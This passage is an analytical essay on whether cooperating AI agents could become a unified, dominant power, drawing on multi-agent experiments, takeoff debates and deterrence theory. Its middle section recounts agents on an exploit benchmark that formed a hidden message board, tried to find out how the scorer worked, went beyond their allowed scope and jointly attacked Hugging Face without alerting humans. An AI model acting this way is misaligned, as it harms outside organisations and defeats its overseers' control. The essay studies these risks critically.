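The company's clearest advantage was speed. Zarov and colleagues estimated that, without delays from busy servers, it would reach similar scores about three times as fast as one agent with the same number of tokens, and nearly twice as fast as the separate agents. It was not eight or nine times as fast because, on most tests, between a quarter and a half of its output came from steps that had to be done one after another.

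Speed could matter a lot to the argument from cooperation, since a group that finishes each round sooner can reinvest sooner. But about nine agents gave a threefold increase in speed, which is less than proportional to the group's size. None of these experiments let a group use what it had produced to add members or improve them, so they did not test the second meaning of "compound".

The evidence supports a small gain from having up to nine agents work as a group on professional tasks that they can divide and then combine. It is unknown whether this gain grows, levels off or disappears with hundreds of agents, because the larger runs lacked the same controls. Zhan and colleagues' pandoc task would be a practical way to test this. Researchers could compare 128 agents that share their work with 128 that work alone, and with one agent that has as many tokens as a group of 128 combined.

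## Whether many agents would pursue one aim

In most experiments on groups of AI agents, researchers give the group a task and measure how well it performs. The claim that cooperating agents could outmatch everyone else depends on good teamwork, but it also assumes that the agents would keep working towards the same end even when their instructions or interests conflicted.

### What "cooperation" can mean

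People use the word "cooperation" for three different things, and an agent can do any one of them without the others. Agents share information when one posts a result that another can use, as rival scientists do when they publish. They divide work when each does part of an assigned job. They hold to a common aim when they keep pursuing it against their instructions, or against rivals who want something else.

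Sharing information and dividing work can be enough for AI agents to become more capable as a group and to reinvest that gain, but it doesn't make them a single power if they serve rival owners.

If one company or government owns all the agents and they obey it, they share the aim it gives them. They then only need to divide the work, and any dominance they achieve belongs to the owner. The argument requires agents that pursue an aim of their own only if its conclusion is that the agents themselves would escape control and become dominant.

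Agents can have goals of the same form without sharing an aim. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, give the example of traders who each want to maximise their own profit but are still rivals. In a coding system with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer, by contrast, the agents have different roles but no goals apart from the system's. Lee and colleagues would call that group a "hive-mind" rather than a society.

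Agents that share an aim may still fail to act together. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this "miscoordination". They use "conflict" for when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and "collusion" for when agents cooperate in ways people do not want, as when competing sellers fix prices.

### When a group counts as one agent

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* proposes counting a group as a collective agent if people can successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as one rational decision-maker with a goal. The predictions must hold when circumstances change, but the test does not depend on what the group's members think. A thousand clocks that strike noon together would do so whatever happened, so assuming they have a goal does not help predict what they do. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a group whose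 parts never adjust to anything outside themselves cannot be an agent in any useful sense.

The members of a group need not share the goal that the group pursues. In a common type of learning system, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to get the highest prediction, while the critic only tries to predict accurately. Neither aims at the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does. Someone who inspected each part's goal separately could therefore miss the goal of the whole system.

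The paper also describes a simulation of five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on how much pollution to allow. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, then predicted each country's new pollution level by treating the country as one agent. They compared these predictions with the assumption that nothing would change.

| How the country decides | Change in prediction error |
|---|---|
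| Voters pay for the costs their votes impose on others | 95% lower |
| The median vote wins | 89% lower |
| One randomly chosen citizen decides | 9% higher |

The simulation is simplified, and a random choice is hard to predict anyway. But it shows that a group's unity can depend on how it makes decisions as well as on who its members are. Copies of one AI model might have very similar preferences and still not act as one agent if nothing combined those preferences into a joint decision.

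### Reasons for and against unity among copies

Copies of a model share weights, so they begin with the same habits of reasoning and dispositions from training. If one copy is inclined to cheat on a hard task, others probably are too. Copies may also understand one another easily and arrive at the same plan without discussing it.

Copies of the same agent may have a reason to cooperate that other agents lack. Suppose two agents can each share a discovery or withhold it. If both share, each gains 3, and if both withhold, each gains 1. If only one shares, it gains nothing and the other gains 5. Withholding is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so two ordinary self-interested agents end up with 1 each. But a copy that expects its twin to reason exactly as it does might consider only the outcomes in which both make the same choice, and so decide to share. *Causal Foundations of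 Collective Agency* notes that such cases may call for a different notion of rationality, and that a group can count as one agent under one notion but not under another.

The reasoning in this example works only while the copies face the same decision. After a week working for different people, two copies would have different information and instructions, and each might earn its reward separately. Separate rewards alone can prevent cooperation, as they did in the larger teams of Claude Opus 4.8 described earlier.

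Shared weights also don't favour any particular aim. If training has made a model reluctant to break its instructions, every copy inherits the reluctance. Copying makes agents more likely to behave alike, which could mean that nearly all of them obey or nearly all rebel.

Agents can become more alike or more different as they interact. According to Lee and colleagues, one experiment found that populations of agents develop shared conventions and strong collective biases even when no individual starts with a bias. In another, agents that began identical settled into different roles. Agents also tend to follow their peers when they are unsure of themselves and the peers seem confident. But agents can share a convention without sharing an aim, just as people who all drive on the left can be going to different places.

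Lee and colleagues also cite studies in which AI agents competing in a market colluded to divide it between them without being told to. This is evidence that agents with separate goals can cooperate against people's wishes. It is weaker evidence that they would stay united, because each member of a cartel still seeks its own profit and may leave when it can earn more alone. Competition can instead lead agents to use up a resource they all depend on.

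### The Hugging Face incident

In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced AI agents as rare and often tightly controlled. In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an AI has to break into a program through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they did not stay isolated. The main independent account of what they did is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

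The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness does not allow a break-in. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed traces of one another in a shared software system and turned part of it into a message board. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of one experimental OpenAI model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

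METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. They had worked out within hours how to produce the answers it required, but they believed an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained improperly. They hoped to find information about this scorer at Hugging Face. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

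METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one motive allowed per agent. The system found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and a wish to help other agents or strengthen the group in 21. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail. They also relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They found that the copies often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and warned that this reliance may have made the group seem more coordinated than it was. The figures for messages and participants are therefore more reliable than the account of motives.

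Each agent's task gave it a narrow aim, which was to pass its own test. A general way of cheating would help all of them, and one agent's success did not reduce another's chance of passing. If only ten agents could have passed, they would have had a reason to keep their discoveries secret, as the traders do.

### How united the agents were

The agents exchanged information and also assigned work to each other. One agent with a large computing budget left sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that this agent had started. Other agents coordinated the attack itself. The group developed rules about who owned a piece of shared work and how others could veto changes to it. After one agent mistakenly posted a message under another's name, some began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who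 had sent them.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack once it made progress. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and many recognised that attacking an outside company was out of scope. They were therefore pursuing a common aim against their instructions, not just sharing information or dividing an assigned task.

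A few agents held back. One decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Copies of the same model can thus judge the same conduct differently, but in this case too few dissented to stop the rest.

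Some agents also took risks for the group. An agent stops running when it submits its work, so an agent working alone cannot learn how the scorer handles the submission. In a group, an agent could arrange for information to reach the others after it had stopped, though it might fail its own task by doing so. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. This looks like a gain from working as a group, but the evidence lacks the controls that a fair test needs.

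These sacrifices were often smaller than they seem, because many volunteers had already seen an improperly obtained answer and believed the scorer would fail them anyway. One with a large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and agreed. Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and apparently gave in after a fellow agent told it the result would save hundreds of others. The agent that first thought of gathering information this way cancelled its attempt because the risk to its task was too high. Even so, METR did not notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing.

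It is also unclear whether the agents were loyal to one another or just did what they were told. They may have treated requests on the board as instructions, and a researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases. An agent that habitually obeys teammates might join whatever group it met, and leave just as easily if somebody it trusted told it to stop.

The agents also hindered one another. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when nobody answered. Another found that somebody had overwritten shared work it had asked others to leave alone. The agents found no general way past the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR could not tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them.

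Nobody has applied the criterion in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* to these records, but parts of them would fit a single agent that wanted to pass the test. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects when the attack began to look promising. The agent that had sent so many assignments seemed to lose interest in the attack when its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and the test. A stricter check would be to tell such a group that no scorer reads the record of its work. A group that only wanted to pass would submit its answers and stop, while one that had come to want access for its own sake would continue the attack.

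### How long a shared aim could last

The common effort that METR studied lasted about four days. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR does not know why but suspects that something outside the group shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face removed the remaining agents from its systems the next day.

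Crawley and Tanaka count an AI system as a new member of a population when it starts taking part and can help add others, even if it was already running. By that definition, the group grew from one agent to about 1,200 in a few days. But it recruited from agents that OpenAI had started and was paying to run. Its growth is evidence that agents can recruit one another quickly, but not that such a group could survive on its own resources.

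The agents showed some signs of continuity. When the agent that founded the board was running short of budget, it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which took over its research. After 13 July, another set of agents found the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. Instructions and findings can therefore outlast the agents that wrote them, as they do in a human organisation, as long as the place that stores them survives.

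OpenAI says its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 6 July, it replaced the shared system and erased the messages on it, but two days later new agents began to communicate through the replacement. The founder of the main board did not know that others had started a different one about five hours earlier. The agents seem to have tended to form groups even without remembering an earlier one. If that tendency comes from a model's weights, it could last as long as people use the model. The aim of each group, however, changed with its tasks.

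A lasting aim would continue after the agents' task changed. Researchers could test for one by giving the same agents new problems that they could solve honestly, leaving the board in place, and checking whether any of them returned to the old project. METR could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it after the incident.

OpenAI also set the limits of METR's investigation, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants full inquiries into such incidents, which could take weeks or months, to cover both questions. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter called OpenAI's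 terms extremely restrictive and suggested that the law should require independent investigations of serious incidents.

The incident also did not test whether agents would keep cooperating if they had rival owners. All of them worked for OpenAI on the same benchmark. A few copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined, which suggests that agents need not share the same weights to cooperate, but both models came from the same company. A more demanding experiment would give agents from different developers opposing instructions and a private channel, then measure how many kept to a joint plan when they could gain more by abandoning it.

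## Whether greater capability would be decisive

A group of agents could share an aim and work well together but still be unable to defeat the people and machines that opposed it. To prevail, it would need a decisive strategic advantage. A reader commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of the online guide to Bostrom's book, gives Bostrom's standard for this as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whoever holds such an advantage could take over, but may never try, or may try and fail through bad luck.

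### Doing harm without prevailing

The power to do enormous damage is much easier to get than the power to dominate, because an attacker can do the damage with one success but must overcome everyone who could stop it in order to dominate. Suppose there are 20 well-defended targets and the outcomes of the attacks are independent. An attacker with a 10 per cent chance against each target has an 88 per cent chance of breaching at least one. Even with a 90 per cent chance against each, it has only a 12 per cent chance of breaching all 20. The difference would be smaller if all the targets ran the same software and had the same flaws.

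The American monopoly on atomic bombs in 1945 shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of power apart. In the guide's discussion, one reader suggests that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its few bombs while building more. Another replies that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might just have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. KatjaGrace adds that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group would have found it hard to dominate the same way.

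*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the military advantages that AI might bring into two tiers. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but leave their nuclear weapons working. It could come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or from much better drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the nuclear threat, perhaps by revealing the position of every submarine and mobile launcher, or by shooting down any missile fired in reply. Only a strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, because a rival that can still destroy the leader's cities can refuse to submit.

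### From a lead in time to a lead in capability

People usually describe the gap between AI developers in months. Each time capability doubles within that lead, the gap in capability also doubles, so the same delay matters much more when progress is fast. This is also true of the delay before rivals copy a leader's improvements.

| Lead in time | Gap if capability doubles every four months | Gap if capability doubles every two weeks |
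|---|---|---|
| 10.5 days | 1.06 times | 1.7 times |
| 3 months | 1.7 times | About 90 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | About 400 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | About 70 million times |

AI's time horizons have recently doubled roughly every four months. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models by about four months. At that pace, they would be about half as capable. If progress sped up to a doubling every two weeks and the delay stayed the same, the gap would grow to about 400-fold. Ord lists this widening among the dangers of recursive self-improvement because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The figure of 70 million assumes 26 doublings in a row, which would probably run into a limit on training time or hardware.

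A lead in capability does not necessarily make one side stronger. If a doubling means that the same chips can do twice as much AI work, a rival can cancel a 1.7-fold gap by running 1.7 times as many chips, but it could not cancel a 90-fold gap this way because nobody could buy that many chips in time.

The leader's size matters too. In the guide's discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers a project that spends $1 billion a year. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. At 10,000 times, it would produce the equivalent of $10 trillion a year, a modest share of world output. A company that spent $100 billion a year would reach $10 trillion with a 100-fold gain, not far above the 90-fold gap in the table. But this comparison works only if the company becomes more productive at everything, including whatever it needs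 to win a conflict, and not just at AI research.

### Christiano's gradual takeoff

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world gradually enough for others to keep up. AI Impacts quotes his test for a "slow takeoff", which is that world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this slow takeoff would involve much faster growth than any in the past, because doubling in four years requires about 19 per cent a year.

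Christiano argues that somebody will build a slightly worse version of any powerful AI first. Before AI can make the economy grow by 100 per cent a year, there should be AI that can make it grow by 50 per cent, probably years earlier. By the time the most capable systems arrive, companies and armies will already depend on systems nearly as good. In a passage he later debated with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that the main disagreement is about the period before superintelligence exists. People who expect a sudden leap imagine superintelligence arriving in a world much like today's, whereas Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world by then.

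Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thinks a small group of people or AI systems could take over without a sudden jump in technology, but that this is less likely than a takeover after one.

### Kokotajlo's reply and his correction

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts Christiano's forecast of something like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed, but still gives at least a 30 per cent chance that one AI project will be able to take over the world.

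He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of about four months to three years should give as much advantage as 30 years used to, and leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

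Kokotajlo also explains how a project could stay ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, by using everything that others publish and keeping its own results secret. Secrets leak, but the Soviet Union still needed four more years to build a bomb despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. He doubts that rivals could easily pool their research against the leader, because so much of AI progress comes from a few talented people talking face to face. This obstacle would be weaker if AI systems did the research, since allies could then share a researcher by copying a file.

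In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later identified a mistake in his own argument. He had measured the leader's advantage sometimes in secret discoveries and sometimes in time. Suppose the world makes 100 relevant discoveries a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows about, so it is three years ahead. If everyone's progress becomes ten times faster, the leader still has its 300 secret discoveries, but rivals can make that many in less than four months.

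He had assumed that faster progress would shrink the lead needed for victory but not the actual lead. If both shrink tenfold, acceleration brings the leader no closer to domination. The table shows the same result. If the doubling time falls from four months to two weeks and a three-month lead shrinks in proportion, the lead becomes 10.5 days and the gap is still 1.7-fold.

Whether acceleration favours the leader therefore depends on where the extra speed comes from. If the speed comes from a company's own AI researchers and their discoveries stay inside the company, a three-month lead can survive and the gap can grow to 90-fold. If it comes mainly from tools and ideas that everyone can use, as Hanson expected, the lead in time shrinks. In one example from Kokotajlo, 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public sources, and its lead in discoveries grows a little while its lead in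 time shrinks sharply.

Kokotajlo did not give up the conclusion entirely. He thinks that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive lead, though he offers no calculation for this. One commenter suggested that spying and leaks might speed up less than AI research, which would help the leader keep its secrets. Kokotajlo agreed but wasn't sure this would outweigh the shrinking lead. He also reports that Christiano considers a decisive lead plausible for a major country but not for a company. Kokotajlo answers that a company need not defeat its government in a war if it can take control of it through lobbying, activism and some trickery.

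### Narrow and broad capability

A project could be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve AI software, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow capability has to grow for AI research to accelerate.

There are good reasons to think AI's ability to improve software could accelerate without its other abilities doing the same. AI gets quick, clear feedback on many software changes but much less on whether a negotiation or a business plan was wise, and data on such matters may be scarce. Computers also already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so existing methods may be enough to surpass human ability in software but not elsewhere.

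Cunningham and colleagues cover this case by adding a term to their condition for acceleration. The term measures whether each software improvement adds more or less to broad capability than the last. Suppose the feedback within AI research has a strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1. If each 1 per cent improvement in software reduces the effect of further improvements on broad capability by 0.3 per cent, the total for broad capability is 0.9, which is below the threshold, so AI research speeds up while growth in everything else slows.

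Such an acceleration might bring solutions to famous mathematical problems and new materials from computational chemistry while progress in messier subjects stayed slow. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system aimed at scoring well on benchmarks might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while in use, and that either could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

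They admit that this clean division is a simplification. Fast progress would probably cover most tasks where answers are easy to check, including much of programming. Breaking into computers is partly such a task, because an attacker can usually tell whether it got in. Success is harder to check in persuading a parliament or commanding an army. A leader with only narrow superiority might therefore become extremely good at one means of attack without knowing how to rule.

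### Capability and power

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, has no clear threshold of particular significance and would have no immediate impact on the world. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what it is in a position to do. A system that could run a bank well has no power over the bank's money until somebody gives it access to the accounts or it takes that access itself.

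Business experience so far supports them on speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

But slow adoption by the average firm is weak evidence about a company or army that reorganises itself around AI as fast as it can. People may also hand power to a system because it is capable, if those who give it more access outperform those who hold back. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises concern about the loss of "meaningful" human control, and *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a commentary on it, stresses that people who keep control in name but cannot exercise it have still lost it. In the Hugging Face attack, agents went beyond the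 access OpenAI had intended to give them. These replies weaken any claim that people can always keep power away from capable systems, but they don't establish that a system could gain enough power to overcome all resistance.

Physical production is one large obstacle, because a new weapon has no effect until it has been built and tested. If designing a weapon takes three years and building it takes five, an AI that finished the design in a week would reduce the total from eight years to about five. The leader's rivals could use those five years to catch up or intervene. Most weapons that might give a state a strategic monopoly would need a lot of manufacturing. For example, missile defence requires interceptors, and searching for submarines requires sensors across the oceans.

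An AI might avoid much of this by using what other people already have. Some readers of *Superintelligence 7* compare this with Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others point out that the Spanish had many local allies and brought diseases to which they were immune. Kokotajlo, in the same discussion, thinks the allies make the example more relevant. An AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. The AI would then have to build much less, but it would depend on its allies until late in the war, and they might turn against it.

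Agents also need hardware, which somebody else usually owns. An owner can switch off a data centre, and a government can seize one. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, Christiano thinks that a very productive AI company is more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start seizing other people's. Control of hardware is a strong check on agents that act against their owner, unless they have copies running elsewhere. It offers little protection against a state that runs its own data centres and uses the agents for its own ends. Hendrycks and colleagues expect advanced chips to become a basis of national power, because a country that can run many capable AI agents gains the equivalent of a skilled workforce.

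### What cyber tests can show

Cyberattacks require little manufacturing and can begin at once, so they may be the quickest way to turn capability into power. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that models were rapidly getting better at completing cyberattacks without human help. Its tests include simulated networks, known as ranges, that models can attack without harming anyone.

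A model that succeeds in a cyber range has shown that it can find weaknesses and combine them into a longer attack, so it is dangerous to poorly defended organisations. But a range's designers normally make sure there is a way in, and there may be no defenders to notice an intruder and shut it out. Against a real government, the attacker would also have to keep its access after being discovered and use it to make people obey. Each attack may reveal a weakness that defenders can repair. Even a cyberweapon that disabled a whole country's infrastructure would reach only the lower of Hendrycks and colleagues' two tiers, since the country could still have working nuclear weapons.

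Defenders can also use AI to search their own code for weaknesses before an attacker does, and they have permission to change it. However, they have to repair every serious weakness, while an attacker needs only one, and repairs are useless until people install them. If AI attacks became twice as effective every two weeks, a hospital that updated its systems every three months would, just before each update, face attacks about 90 times as effective as those the previous update was designed to stop.

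A more informative test would put a defending AI in the range and vary how much older it is than the attacker. If an attacking model beat a defender four months older than itself but lost to one two months older, researchers could directly estimate how much lead time an attack requires. They would still need separate evidence about whether successful attacks could together give the attacker control.

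### Rivals who act early

States that expect a competitor to gain a decisive advantage have a reason to stop it while they still can. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if one state tried to gain a strategic monopoly through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, either covertly, by interfering with the training of its models, or openly, by bombing its data centres. Each state expects this, so none makes the attempt. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe that sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers already deter each other in this way.

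Their historical examples also show why the threat might fail. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened, and both countries built their weapons. A government may recognise the danger and still decide that war is worse, especially if it is unsure how close its rival is to success.

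AI progress is harder to detect than a fleet or a missile field. Other states can see a new data centre, but a better training method may leave no visible sign, and Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" as progress speeds up. Delays in reporting make this worse. If capability doubled every two weeks, a spy's report that took a month to arrive would describe a system that had since become more than four times as capable.

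Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to make their data centres more transparent to one another and to agree in advance on how they would respond to a dangerous project. These measures make it harder for anyone to build a decisive lead in secret, but they also give each state better information about what to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose keeping data centres far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people.
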